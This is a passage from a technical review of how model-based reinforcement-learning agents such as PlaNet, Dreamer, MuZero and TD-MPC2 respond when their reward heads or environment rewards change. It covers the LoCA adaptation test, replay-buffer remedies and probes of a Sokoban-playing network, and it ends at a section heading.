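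Since PlaNet compares only predicted rewards, a reward edit takes full effect at the next action. Suppose PlaNet is in the middle of the corridor, where a positive action moves it right and a negative one moves it left. In the first round, about 92 random sequences (9%) reach T2 within 12 moves, and about as many reach T1. After the edit, reaching T2 gives a reward of 2 and reaching T1 gives 1, so the best 100 sequences include all 92 that reach T2 and only eight that reach T1. PlaNet therefore samples mostly moves to the right in the next round and immediately turns towards T2.

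From the cell beside T1, PlaNet probably wouldn't head for T2, even though T2 is eleven moves away, within the 12-move limit, and its reward of 2 beats the reward of 1 at T1. PlaNet compares futures using only the reward head, but it can compare only the ones it samples, and just one random sequence in 2,048 goes right eleven times in a row. A sample of 1,000 contains such a sequence about 39% of the time, and even then nearly all of the other 99 sequences in the best 100 end at T1. The next round of sampling would therefore favor moving left, and PlaNet would take the reward of 1.

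The agent averaged 816 out of a possible 1,000 points on the six tasks in the PlaNet paper. The same search with a perfect simulator averaged 880. A version that took the best of 1,000 random sequences without refining them did worse on every task.

### PlaNet and Dreamer with the same world model

Hafner and colleagues ran the first Dreamer and PlaNet, which has the same world model, on 20 control tasks. After 5 million steps, Dreamer averaged 823 points and PlaNet averaged 332. Dreamer took about 3 hours of computing per million steps, and PlaNet took 11.

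Most of Dreamer's lead over PlaNet seems to come from its critic, which PlaNet lacks, rather than from when each agent uses its reward head. The Dreamer team also tested an actor without a critic, which helps separate the two differences. Like Dreamer, this actor uses the reward head only in training, but like PlaNet, it ignores rewards beyond the steps it imagines. Both it and PlaNet did well on tasks that need only quick reactions, such as walking, and failed on ones that need longer preparation, such as swinging up a double pendulum. With 20-step rollouts, the full Dreamer beat both alternatives on 16 of the 20 tasks and tied on the other four.

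The comparison may also have handicapped PlaNet. Both agents repeated each action for two frames, whereas the original PlaNet experiments used between two and eight, chosen separately for each task. When the task was to swing up a pole on a cart, a 12-action plan covered 96 frames in the original experiments but would cover only 24 at two frames per action.

Neither paper gives a trained agent a new reward, so their scores don't show which agent would be easier to redirect, but we can roughly compare the computation each would need. PlaNet imagines 60 million steps in every 500-action episode. One update of the first Dreamer imagines 2,500 rollouts of 15 steps, or 37,500 steps. If a new actor took 100,000 updates to learn the new task, that would be 3.75 billion imagined steps, about as many as PlaNet uses in 60 episodes. Each imagined step takes more computation in Dreamer's training, which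 also has to calculate gradients, but once trained, the actor wouldn't need to imagine any more steps. Redirecting a planner therefore takes less computation than training a new actor for a short job, but more for a long one.

### Reversing the objective of a planner

Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, did change the task after training. Their planner, PLDM, learns an encoder and a latent dynamics model from recordings that contain no rewards. It has no reward head either. Given an image of a goal, it searches for the actions that minimize

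cost = Σ ‖z_goal − ẑₜ‖

where z_goal is the encoding of the goal image and ẑₜ is the latent state that the model predicts for step t. It makes a new plan at every step.

Sobal and colleagues trained PLDM and five learned policies on a simulated world of two rooms joined by a door. For the new task, another agent chased the controlled one along the shortest path, and the controlled agent had to stay at least 1.4 pixels away for 100 steps. They gave PLDM the chaser's position as its "goal" and reversed the sign of the cost, so that the planner looked for actions that took the controlled agent as far from the chaser as possible. They did no further training.

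Four of the learned policies couldn't attempt this task, because the only goal they accept is a state to reach. The fifth, HILP, has a latent space in which distance reflects the number of steps between two states, and a policy that can move in any direction through that space. Reversing the direction made HILP run away from the chaser. PLDM escaped more often than HILP and stayed farther away.

HILP's result also matters for Dreamer because it shows that a learned policy can sometimes pursue a different objective without new training. The policy can switch immediately if it takes the objective as an input, as Dreamer 4's policy does with task labels.

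The planner, PLDM, had an advantage when the task or the layout was new. It was the only method that coped well with unfamiliar mazes, even after training on just five. But on the original task of reaching a goal, with plenty of good data, it succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 100% for HILP. When none of the recordings went through the door, PLDM fell to 34%, while HILP stayed at 100%. PLDM was also about 100 times slower to run than the learned policies. All of these tests used a simple moving point, so the results may not carry over to robots.

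Reversing PLDM's cost is a cleaner change of goal than editing MuZero's reward head, which might change only a belief about rewards. PLDM's cost isn't trained to fit anything, so the reversed cost can't be a false belief about rewards.

*JEPA-TTT* (2026) reverses this experiment. Its agent plans with a pretrained, frozen reward head while the dynamics model keeps learning during the test. When the environment's physics changed, the old dynamics model predicted a higher return for the worse of two plans. After adapting, the model ranked them correctly. The agent's choice changed although the reward head's weights did not, as we would expect from a corrected belief. *Adapt for Planning, not Just Prediction* (2026) also studies how a planner should update its dynamics model during a test without changing its objective.

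### Old values in TD-MPC2

Most planners also have a value head, which brings back the problem of MuZero's leaf values. TD-MPC2, from Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, searches much as PlaNet does, with 512 sequences per round, 24 of them proposed by a policy prior. It plans only three steps ahead and scores each sequence by

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³Q

Here each r is a predicted reward, and Q is the learned value of everything after the third step. The discount is 0.99 on the control tasks that PlaNet and Dreamer also used. If every step brought the same reward, the three predicted rewards would make up about 3% of the score, and the old value Q would make up the other 97%.

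If a simulated cheetah has learned to run forward at full speed for a reward of 1 per step, its value is about 100. Someone then replaces the reward head with one that rewards running backward, up to 1 per step, but leaves the value head alone. A three-step plan to keep running forward would earn no new reward, but it would still score 97.0 from the old value. Braking and turning round could add at most 2.97 in new rewards, so the planner would choose this only if it lowered the old value by less than about 3.1 points, or roughly three steps of full-speed running. The old value would probably fall by more than that, because the cheetah would have to regain its speed afterwards to collect the old reward, and the planner would then keep it running forward.

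A very large new reward could outweigh the old value estimates, as it could in MuZero. Otherwise, the value head has to learn the new task before the planner can plan well for it.

Hansen and colleagues trained one agent on 70 tasks, then fine-tuned all of it, not only the reward head, on each of ten new tasks, starting with no stored experience of the new task. After 20,000 steps, the fine-tuned agent scored about twice as high as one trained from scratch, though the benefit varied between tasks. Some of the new tasks had a familiar body and a different reward. For example, the agent learned to run forward as a cheetah after it had already learned to run backward. Because fine-tuning changed every network, we can't tell from the scores how much of the adaptation happened in the value head.

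The multi-task version can also be given a different goal by changing a learned task label, which feeds into its encoder, dynamics model, reward head, value head and policy prior. Switching between two learned labels therefore changes the predicted rewards and values together, which avoids the mismatch in the cheetah example. A new task has no learned label, so Hansen and colleagues started from the label of a similar task and trained from there. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists transfer between tasks as an open problem for agents of this kind.

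### MuZero after a change of reward

The closest experiment on MuZero itself is in *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer* (Walker, Vértes and colleagues, 2023). It used a variant that also learns to predict its own future latent states. The agent first explored with a reward for novelty instead of any task reward. A small network learned to predict the output of a fixed random network, and the reward was its squared error, which is large for unfamiliar observations. MuZero's reward head learned to predict this novelty reward, and the search favored actions expected to lead to more of it.

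Walker and colleagues trained an agent for 150 million steps in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft, then switched it to the game's own reward, which is mostly one point for each new achievement in an episode. After a million more steps, the agent reached a reward of 12.7, compared with 8.5 for a MuZero agent that started from scratch.

They then repeated the second stage, keeping only some of the trained parts and resetting the others to random weights. This agent has one set of heads for its present state and another for imagined states. Keeping the old reward and value heads for the present state made no difference. Keeping the policy prior clearly helped, as did keeping the dynamics model. Keeping the heads for imagined states, which include policy, reward and value heads, gave a small further improvement.

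So the components trained to predict novelty and its long-run value were of little use for the new reward, while the policy prior was useful even though it had learned to seek novelty. Walker and colleagues attribute this to the prior's role in guiding the search. A prior that favours competent movement can help with many tasks, but the prior in the corridor has learned only to go left and would hinder the search.

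The study best isolated the change of reward in RoboDesk, a simulated robot arm at a desk, where only the reward differed between the two stages. Exploring first made the agent learn faster, especially on the harder tasks, but didn't improve its final success rate. In a third environment, where the new tasks also involved unfamiliar objects, the advantage over starting from scratch was small and disappeared after about 20 million frames.

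These agents all kept learning after the change. Walker and colleagues chose this design because they expected that resetting components without retraining would ruin performance and reveal nothing. The results therefore show which components help MuZero relearn, but not how a frozen MuZero would behave. A frozen agent would also have to rely on its old dynamics model, which He and colleagues found to be least accurate for behaviour unlike the agent's own, the kind a new reward often requires.

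### Training a new Dreamer actor

A Dreamer agent without a planner has to train its actor to pursue a new reward. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) tested how well this works when the reward arrives only after the agent has finished exploring to train its world model.

Their agent, Plan2Explore, also begins without a task reward. Five small networks each predict the encoding of the next image, and the exploring actor gets a reward equal to the variance of their predictions:

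D = 1/(K − 1) · Σ (μₖ − μ̄)²

K is the number of networks, μₖ is one network's prediction, and μ̄ is the average. The predictions differ in unfamiliar situations and converge with more training data. They converge even for random events, because all five networks learn to predict the same average outcome. Dreamer's imagination training can then find routes to places where the predictions still differ, including places the agent has never visited.

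After exploration, the researchers specify a task with a reward function. They use it to label the stored experience with rewards and train a new reward head on the labels. A new actor and critic then learn the task in imagination. The agent takes no further steps in the environment before the test.

Over 20 control tasks, Plan2Explore averaged 564 points. A Dreamer agent that had received the task reward all along averaged 695, and an agent whose world model had learned from random actions averaged 342. Sekar and colleagues describe Plan2Explore as almost matching the ordinary Dreamer, which is fair for some tasks only:

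| Task | Plan2Explore, reward supplied afterwards | Dreamer, reward supplied throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper hop | 433 | 337 |
| Cheetah run | 784 | 889 |
| Walker walk | 911 | 966 |
| Quadruped walk | 183 | 921 |
| Reacher hard | 67 | 438 |

In a second experiment, the agent explored for a million steps and then practised each task for 150,000. Its average score over eight tasks was 644, compared with 700 for Dreamer.

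The researchers also gave new rewards to an ordinary Dreamer agent that had collected all its experience while learning to make the cheetah run forward. The new tasks were running backward, flipping forward and flipping backward. For running backward, for example, the reward was the backward speed divided by 10 metres per second, limited to between 0 and 1. New actors trained in this agent's world model failed at all three tasks, doing about as well as actors trained in a world model that had learned from random exploration. Plan2Explore did well at all three.

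A new reward and a new actor are therefore not always enough. The ordinary Dreamer had little experience of moving backward, so its world model probably could not predict which actions would move the agent that way. PlaNet's search would probably have failed with the same world model, since its plans depend on those predictions. In the corridor, this would be like giving a large reward to T2 when the agent has never been there.

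### Which parts of the old Dreamer are worth keeping

Sekar and colleagues trained a new actor and critic for each task. In *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels*, Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2022) tested whether reusing the actor and critic from exploration would help. They let DreamerV2 agents explore for up to 2 million frames under various exploration rewards, then gave each agent 100,000 frames to learn a task. The twelve tasks comprised four each for a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm called Jaco.

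Keeping the old world model improved the scores most. Keeping the old critic consistently lowered them, so the researchers discarded it. Keeping the old actor raised the walker's scores slightly and the four-legged robot's a lot, but lowered the arm's.

Rajeswar and colleagues attribute the difference to how often each task gives a reward. The walking robots get some reward for almost any movement, so an actor that already moves around a lot soon finds out what earns reward. The arm is rewarded only near a target, and an actor that has learned to keep leaving its starting position may miss it. The old actor seems to bring habits that can help with one new reward and hinder another. The old critic's estimates are tied more closely to the old reward. Part of the harm from reusing them may come from their size, though, because the exploration and task rewards were on different scales.

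The team also added a planner, Dyna-MPC, which refines action sequences much as PlaNet does but uses the actor to suggest some of them and the critic to help score them. Selective transfer alone raised Plan2Explore's normalized score from 77% to 83%, and adding the planner raised it to 89%.

In one test, Rajeswar and colleagues trained the reward head for a new task in advance and let the agent plan with it immediately, without fine-tuning. This agent did better than a Dreamer agent trained from scratch on the task for 100,000 frames, but worse than the fine-tuned agents. This shows that a Dreamer world model can let an agent with a planner change its behaviour quickly. The fine-tuned agents had also seen 100,000 more frames, so their lead doesn't come only from having trained an actor. The more fine-tuning changed the world model's predictions for a task, the worse the original model did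 at planning compared with the fine-tuned one (correlation −0.62).

### The cost of redirecting each design

| Agent | What has to change | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| HILP | The direction given to the policy | No training or planning |
| PlaNet | The plan | 120,000 predicted rewards for every action |
| PLDM | The plan | No training, but about 100 times slower to run than learned policies |
| TD-MPC2 | The plan, and usually the value head | 20,000 new steps in the fine-tuning tests |
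| MuZero variant | The plan, and usually the value head and policy prior | 1 million new steps in Crafter |
| Plan2Explore | The reward head, critic and actor | No new steps, but a round of imagination training for each task |

The numbers of new steps don't allow a fair comparison of MuZero and Dreamer, because Sekar and colleagues had a reward function that could label old experience, while Walker and colleagues made their MuZero variant discover the new rewards by acting. That variant also learns from stored experience, so relabelling might have reduced its need for new steps too.

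No published study appears to have edited the reward heads of a frozen MuZero and a frozen Dreamer and compared how the agents then behaved. Dreamer would predictably behave as before, but MuZero's behaviour would depend on how strongly its old values and policy prior favoured its old actions. A second test could replace the outputs of MuZero's value head with correct values for the new reward, to show how much the old values had kept its behaviour from changing. A third test could run PlaNet's search on the frozen Dreamer's world model. If the search reached the new reward while the actor behaved as before, the world model would contain enough information to reach it, and only the actor would need retraining.

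## Changing the reward in the environment and watching the policy

Researchers can change the reward in the environment, let the agent discover the change, and see where the agent goes. The agent's own training then has to correct the reward head, because the researchers don't supply a new one. This kind of experiment was first done with animals.

### Devaluation and the two-step task

Psychologists use outcome devaluation to tell goal-directed actions from habits. In a typical experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then devalue the food, for example by making the rat ill after it eats some away from the lever. When the rat returns to the lever, pressing no longer delivers food, so the rat can't learn anything new about the results of pressing. If it presses less than before, it must be combining two things it learned separately, that the lever brings this food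 and that this food is now bad. If it presses as much as before, it is acting from habit. The experimenters can also offer the rat the food directly to check that it has learned to dislike the food.

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, extended this idea to people with the two-step task. Seventeen people each did about 200 trials, and began each one by choosing between two symbols. Each symbol led to its usual coloured screen 70% of the time and to the other symbol's screen 30% of the time. There they made a second choice, which could win them money. The chances of winning drifted slowly, so they had to keep learning.

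Trials with an unusual transition help show whether a person is relying on habit or planning. Suppose symbol A usually leads to a green screen, but this time it leads to a yellow one and the person wins. Someone relying on habit is more likely to choose A again because a win followed it, while someone who plans is more likely to choose symbol B because it usually leads to yellow. If the win raises the person's estimate for the yellow screen by 0.20, it raises B's value by 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.14 and A's by only 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.06.

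People's choices reflected both habit-like and planned values, with median weights of 61% and 39% in the best-fitting model. MuZero's search similarly mixes fresh predictions with older values.

### The Local Change Adaptation test

van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, turned this into a test for reinforcement-learning agents, called Local Change Adaptation (LoCA). The corridor example uses its rewards. The test has three phases:

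1. The agent trains on the whole environment, with a reward of 4 at T1 and 2 at T2, until it has finished learning.
2. The experimenters cut the reward at T1 to 1 and start every episode in a small zone around T1. The agent can't leave this zone except by ending the episode, so it discovers the new reward but sees nothing of the rest of the environment.
3. The agent trains on the whole environment again, with the new rewards.

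During the third phase, the experimenters regularly pause the learning, start the agent about halfway between T1 and T2, and record the fraction f of episodes in which it reaches T2 in time. The agent's score is its regret:

regret = Σ (1 − f) × (training steps between evaluations)

An agent that failed every evaluation for 10,000 steps and then passed every one would have a regret of 10,000. An agent that plans well should have a regret of 0. The agent learned the way to T2 in phase 1 and the new reward at T1 in phase 2, so it only has to combine them, like the rat at the lever.

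The first experiments used simple agents that store their estimates in lookup tables, on a grid of 25 by 4 cells. The table gives regret, in thousands of steps, for the full test and for agents that learned the new task from scratch.

| Agent | Starting from nothing | LoCA regret |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model, with values recalculated for every state at each step | 7.29 | 0.00 |
| Learned model, with one value updated at each step | 10.25 | 1.72 |
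| Sarsa (no model) | 30.09 | 14.92 |
| Q-learning (no model) | 68.25 | 39.52 |

LoCA regret is different from learning speed. Van Seijen and colleagues added irrelevant information that made the grid look five times larger to the first agent. The agent then learned the task from scratch slightly more slowly than Sarsa did (32.98 against 30.09), but its LoCA regret was still 0.

They also tested models that predict several steps at once. A two-step model takes one action and predicts where the agent will be two steps later, assuming it behaves as usual after that action. This helped a little with learning from scratch, but it raised the LoCA regret from 1.68 to 24.87, and a five-step model raised it to 34.77. In the corridor, for example, an agent that always goes left learns that a step right from the middle will leave it back in the middle two steps later. The model never learns where two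 steps right would lead, so the agent can't plan a route to T2.

### MuZero on Mountain Car

van Seijen and colleagues then tested MuZero on Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. T1 was the top of the hill, and T2 was the bottom, with the car almost at rest.

MuZero's best LoCA regret was 2.24 thousand steps, compared with 7.30 thousand for Sarsa, which has no model. MuZero adapted faster, but it didn't start phase 3 with the right policy. Its regret depended heavily on how much random noise the search mixed into the policy prior at the root. With half as much noise as in the best version, the regret was 5.93 thousand steps, and with twice as much it was 4.35 thousand. When noise made up 60% or more of the prior, the agent never learned the right policy. The improvement from a moderate amount of noise suggests that the old prior was one of the obstacles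 to adapting.

Doubling the number of simulations from 50 to 100 made no substantial difference. This makes sense because the task takes 80 to 120 steps, and a search of 50 simulations can look at most 50 steps ahead. From halfway between T1 and T2, the search will usually reach neither and can compare only leaf values. In that case, even a perfectly corrected reward head couldn't directly affect the agent's choice.

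The researchers also tried PlaNet, the planner that compares only predicted rewards, but it couldn't learn the original task. They think the task was too long for it.

### Why similar agents pass or fail

*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) points out a problem with the regret score. In phase 3 the agent can visit the whole environment again, so almost any learning agent will eventually adapt. A regret of 0 shows that the agent had already adapted in phase 2, but the size of a larger regret reflects ordinary relearning, which may have little to do with planning. So we can't conclude from the 2.24 and the 7.30 that MuZero is about two thirds of the way to ideal planning.

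Their version of the test evaluates the agent during phase 2, while its training is still confined to the zone around T1. An agent passes if it gets close to the best possible average return in both phases 1 and 2. If it fails phase 1, the test is inconclusive.

They compared three table-based agents that all learn a model and that performed about equally well in phase 1:

- One uses its model to update the value of a randomly chosen state at each step. It passed.
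- One updates only the value of the state it is in. It failed, because in phase 2 it is always near T1, so its values everywhere else stay as they were.
- One updates randomly chosen states but uses a two-step model. It also failed, because the model's predictions depend on the agent's old behaviour.

The two failing agents mostly moved back and forth without reaching either end, so they usually earned nothing. Sarsa also failed but earned more, because it kept going to T1 and collecting the reward of 1.

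The same thing would happen in the corridor. Suppose the zone consists of the two cells nearest T1, and the agent updates only the value of its current cell and looks one move ahead. After phase 2, the values in the zone are correct, at 1 and 0.97. In the third cell from T1, going left is now worth 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.94. Going right is worth 3.54, because it leads to a cell whose old value is 3.65, so the agent goes right. In the fourth cell, going left leads back to the third cell, whose old value is 3.76, so the agent goes left. It will move back and forth between these two cells until the episode ends. A frozen MuZero with an edited reward head might hover near T1 for the same reason.

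Wan and colleagues think old values like these are part of the reason for MuZero's result. MuZero's value targets include search values that it stored when it visited each state. During phase 2, the agent can replay old experience from outside the zone, but the targets still contain values from when T1 gave a reward of 4, so replaying that experience teaches the value head the old values again.

### PlaNet and DreamerV2 with two targets

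Wan and colleagues also tested PlaNet and DreamerV2 on Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints that has to keep its tip on a target. They placed two targets, T1 and T2, in opposite corners. Both agents saw only images. To make PlaNet reliable in phase 1, they had to enlarge its search to 25 rounds of 4,000 sequences, each 50 steps long, or 5 million predicted rewards for every action. The original PlaNet used 120,000.

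Both agents failed in phase 2. The researchers then mapped the reward that DreamerV2's reward head predicted for each position of the arm. This tests whether the agent has learned about the new reward at all, as offering the food does for the rat.

DreamerV2 hadn't properly learned the new reward at T1. The agent trains its world model on a replay buffer, a store of past experience, and in phase 2 the buffer still contained a lot of experience in which T1 gave a reward of 4. The reward head therefore predicted too high a reward at T1. It still did so in phase 3, and the agent kept going to the worse target even when the researchers trained it for much longer.

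They also tried clearing the buffer at the start of each phase. The reward head then learned the correct reward for T1, but by the end of phase 2 its predictions for the rest of the environment were completely wrong. Neural networks tend to lose old predictions when they train only on new data, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Clearing the buffer would also have left DreamerV2 with almost no starting points for imagined rollouts outside the zone, so the actor would have had little training there even if the reward head had still predicted T2's reward correctly.

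PlaNet's reward maps showed much the same errors. PlaNet has no value head or actor, so old values or an old policy can't explain its failure. The fault must be in its world model or its search.

The tests on tables and on Reacher gave Wan and colleagues four ways for an agent with a world model to fail:

| Cause of failure | Where they found it |
|---|---|
| Planning updates values only for the current state | A table-based agent and, they believe, MuZero |
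| The model's predictions assume the old policy | A table-based agent with a two-step model |
| A large replay buffer keeps outdated rewards | PlaNet and DreamerV2 |
| A small or cleared buffer makes the networks forget | PlaNet and DreamerV2 |

They also built a simpler agent that avoided all four problems and came close to the best possible return on Mountain Car. Its model shared very little between distant states, so learning about T1 barely affected its predictions for T2. When they replaced the model with neural networks, the agent no longer adapted well.

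### Discarding only the outdated experience

*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) describes a compromise between keeping the whole replay buffer and clearing it. The agent first explores at random and learns which states are only a few actions apart. After that, whenever it reaches a state, it counts the nearby states it has already stored and discards the oldest if there are too many. In phase 2, new experience near T1 gradually replaces the old experience there, while everything stored about T2 stays.

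PlaNet and DreamerV2 train on sequences of steps, so the researchers couldn't delete single steps. Instead, they kept the old sequences and blanked out the rewards in the steps they would otherwise have deleted. The world model could still learn how the arm moves from those steps, but the reward head no longer learned from them that T1 gives 4.

With this change, both agents got close to the best possible return in phase 2, averaged over ten runs. DreamerV2 also passed a harder version in which the targets moved between episodes. The researchers compared its reward maps with those of agents that used ordinary buffers:

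| DreamerV2's replay buffer | Reward head at the end of phase 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Large, ordinary | Predicts about 2.5 at T1, where the reward is 1 | Fails |
| Small, ordinary | Predicts about 1 at T1 but has forgotten T2 | Fails |
| Local forgetting | Predicts about 1 at T1 and remembers T2 | Passes |

The prediction of 2.5 is halfway between the old reward of 4 and the new reward of 1. A reward head trained to minimize squared error will predict the average of the rewards it sees, so it would output 2.5 if half of its training examples from T1 were old. Its prediction for T1 would fall below the reward of 2 at T2 only if fewer than a third of those examples were old, since one third of 4 plus two thirds of 1 is 2. An actor that trains on a reward of 2.5 at T1 and 2 at T2 should keep going to T1, as the agent with the large buffer did.

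Local forgetting also needs much less storage. On Mountain Car, a simpler agent called deep Dyna-Q passed with about 30,000 stored steps, while the best version with an ordinary buffer kept all 4.5 million and failed. In a small grid world, the two largest ordinary buffers let the agent adapt for a while because they held enough new experience of T1 and still enough old experience of T2. Performance fell again as the old experience dropped out.

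*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) came even closer to a pure reward edit. Its world model has several reward heads, each responsible for a different region. The agents consistently settled on three heads: one for T1, one for T2 and one for everywhere else. When an agent meets a reward that doesn't fit its past experience, it works out which region has changed and clears that region's old examples. It then freezes the rest of the world model and trains only that region's reward head.

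PlaNet and Dreamer both passed with this design, and they adapted much faster than with local forgetting. They also passed when the rewards had random noise and the zone around T1 was slippery. After Dreamer detected the new reward, only one reward head in its world model changed, and its policy then changed across the whole environment.

### Outdated rewards and outdated values

MuZero and DreamerV2 both fail the LoCA test, but the score alone doesn't show why. Similarly, a rat that fails a devaluation test might never have learned that the food is bad, or it might know this and press the lever anyway.

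DreamerV2 is like the first rat. Its reward head never became accurate, and when researchers fixed the reward head's training data, the policy changed to match. Imagination training makes this possible because its rollouts start from stored states all over the environment, so the actor can learn to turn away from T1 even in places the agent hasn't visited since the change. The table-based agent that passed did something similar by updating states chosen at random.

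This diagnosis has good support. The reward maps show the error directly, PlaNet makes the same error without a critic or an actor, and two different repairs to the reward predictions restored adaptation. However, the repairs also changed which stored states the agent trained from, which helped keep states near T2 in use, so better reward predictions may not explain the recovery alone. The task was also fairly short. The arm needs about 25 actions on average to reach a target, and Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues warn that longer tasks might require changes to Dreamer's planning as well. In the corridor, we saw that an actor might never discover T2 even with a correct reward head. That didn't happen in Reacher, but it could where the better reward is much further away.

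MuZero may be more like the second rat. If Wan and colleagues are right, its reward head could learn to predict the new reward of 1 at T1 while its value head kept directing the search towards T1. But this diagnosis has much weaker support. They infer it from the algorithm and from the failure of a simple agent with a similar weakness, and they say only that they believe it is part of the explanation. They tested only one task, using an independent programmer's version of MuZero. Neither paper shows what the agent's reward head or value head predicted after the change.

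Other explanations are possible. MuZero's reward head also learns from replayed experience, so it could have been as outdated as DreamerV2's. van Seijen and colleagues suggested that the trouble comes from parts of the agent that depend on its old policy, which would include both the value head and the policy prior. The length of the Mountain Car task suggests that the value head was the main obstacle, because most searches from the middle would have had only its estimates to compare.

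One way to check would be to recalculate the stored search values after the reward changes. MuZero Reanalyze does something similar when it refreshes its value targets. But recorded episodes that ended at T1 would still contain the old reward of 4. Nobody appears to have tested MuZero Reanalyze on LoCA.

The results also bear on whether the environment's reward is the agent's effective objective. That reward changed in all these experiments, and the agents experienced the change many times, but PlaNet and DreamerV2 didn't change their behaviour until their reward heads had the right values for both T1 and T2. While such an agent is learning, its behaviour follows the environment's reward only to the extent that its reward head predicts that reward correctly.

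### Later tests on Dreamer agents

DreamerV3 also has trouble with outdated experience, at least when the physics of the environment changes. In *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, Yang (2026) trained it to make a simulated body walk, then doubled gravity or halved the strength of the motors. With its full buffer of about 150,000 steps, the agent never recovered. Its average return settled at 256 after gravity doubled and 173 after the motors weakened. When Yang cut the buffer to the latest 10,000 steps, the returns rose to 459 and 467.

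Shrinking the buffer worked because the change affected every state, so most of the old experience was wrong. After a smaller increase in gravity, to 1.5 times the original, the agent with the full buffer recovered to a return of about 900, while the one with the smaller buffer levelled off at about 716. In a LoCA test, shrinking the buffer would eventually remove all experience of T2.

*Adaptive World Models* (2024) changed the reward by varying the target speed for a simulated hopper between episodes. A standard Dreamer agent struggled, while versions conditioned on the task adapted. A likely reason is that the same movement earned different rewards in different episodes. Without information about the current target, a reward head can do little better than predict an average.

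The policy does not always follow once the reward head is right, though. Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, trained DreamerV3 on four small grid-world tasks in a row, keeping all of the agent's old experience and the same rewards within each task. By the end, the agent had lost much of its skill at the second task, and its average return there had fallen to between 0.25 and 0.51 in three runs. The reward head still distinguished success from failure on that task as well as it had just after the agent learned it, and the critic still gave high values to the task's states.

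Nijjer then froze the world model and tried to restore the lost skill using only imagined rollouts. Ordinary imagination training failed in all three runs. One run reached a return of 0.84 and then fell back to 0.38, one dropped to 0, and one never got above 0.57. Another method succeeded in all three, bringing returns back up to between 0.85 and 0.92. It scored each imagined rollout with the reward head and the critic and trained the actor to copy the highest-scoring quarter.

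Both methods used the same frozen reward head, so it must have contained enough information to recover the skill. The methods differed in how the actor learned from it. Nijjer suggests that the critic's overly optimistic estimates may have misdirected ordinary imagination training, but hasn't tested this. The evidence comes from three runs on small tasks, and the agent was relearning an old skill instead of responding to a new reward. Still, it shows that a Dreamer agent can have a correct reward head, continue its imagination training and fail to act on what the reward head predicts, so the rat comparison applies to Dreamer too.

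## Looking for an objective inside the policy network

A frozen Dreamer agent picks its actions with the actor alone, so if it has a goal, something in the actor must function as that goal. The actor might represent its destination in an internal variable and compute its moves from that, or it might contain only learned responses, such as "in this state, go left".

The two readings predict different results when someone edits the network. Suppose the actor in the corridor has a separate response for each cell, and someone changes the middle cell's response from "left" to "right". The agent steps right from the middle cell, but the next cell's response is still "left", so it moves back and forth between the two. If the actor instead stores its destination in a variable, changing that variable from T1 to T2 sends the agent right from every cell.

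The corridor is too simple to show whether the network represents T2, though. The actor could have a single response everywhere, "go left", and reversing it would send the agent to T2 even if nothing in the network represented T2. In a maze, getting to a new place takes different moves at different junctions, so reversing one response wouldn't be enough.

An actor might also store a plan, meaning a sequence of future moves for reaching a goal. Editing the plan would change many moves at once, but if the goal is still there, the agent should reach the old destination by another route or replace the edited plan once the editing stops.

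Researchers have tried edits like these on networks that play Sokoban and solve mazes. Those networks learned without a world model, so they are only stand-ins for Dreamer's actor.

### Decoding a quantity and showing that the network uses it

Researchers usually look for a variable in a network by training a linear probe, a simple model that predicts the variable from the network's activations. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about the variable, but the network may not use that information to choose actions. In many agents, for example, the policy and the critic share most of their layers, which have to carry information about value for the critic whether or not the policy depends on it. To test whether the network uses the information to choose actions, researchers change the activations so that the probe's output changes, then check whether the behaviour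 changes to match.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran both tests in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. Their agent has to push four boxes onto four targets and can't pull the boxes. Its network uses a design from Guez and colleagues (2019), in which three recurrent layers run three times before every move. The layers' memory is laid out like the board, with a separate set of numbers for each square.

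| What the probe predicts | Probe's accuracy (F1 score) | Edits that changed the action as intended | Same, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will leave each square | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction in which the agent will leave each square | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box the agent will move | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target the agent will fill | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

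The F1 score penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. For box directions, the best-case score counts an edit as successful if it worked for at least one alternative direction that wouldn't obviously trap the box. The next box was slightly easier to decode than the agent's own direction, but editing it rarely changed what the agent did.

A failed edit doesn't prove that the network ignores a quantity. The team changed the activations for one square at a time, while the rest of the board still carried the old plan. The probe can also pick up the wrong activations. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later found individual channels, each holding one number per square, that carry the planned moves. Directly editing the agent's channels raised the success rate from 20.7% to 53.2%.

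Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) also tried to decode value, and found no sign of separate values for different plans. A probe that read the whole board explained at least 97.7% of the variation in the critic's output, but probes that read one square at a time did much worse. They think the whole-board probe was indirectly counting the squares the agent would step on, which nearly determines the value because each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The probe's accuracy therefore may not show that the agent compares plans by value.

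### Plans inside the Sokoban network

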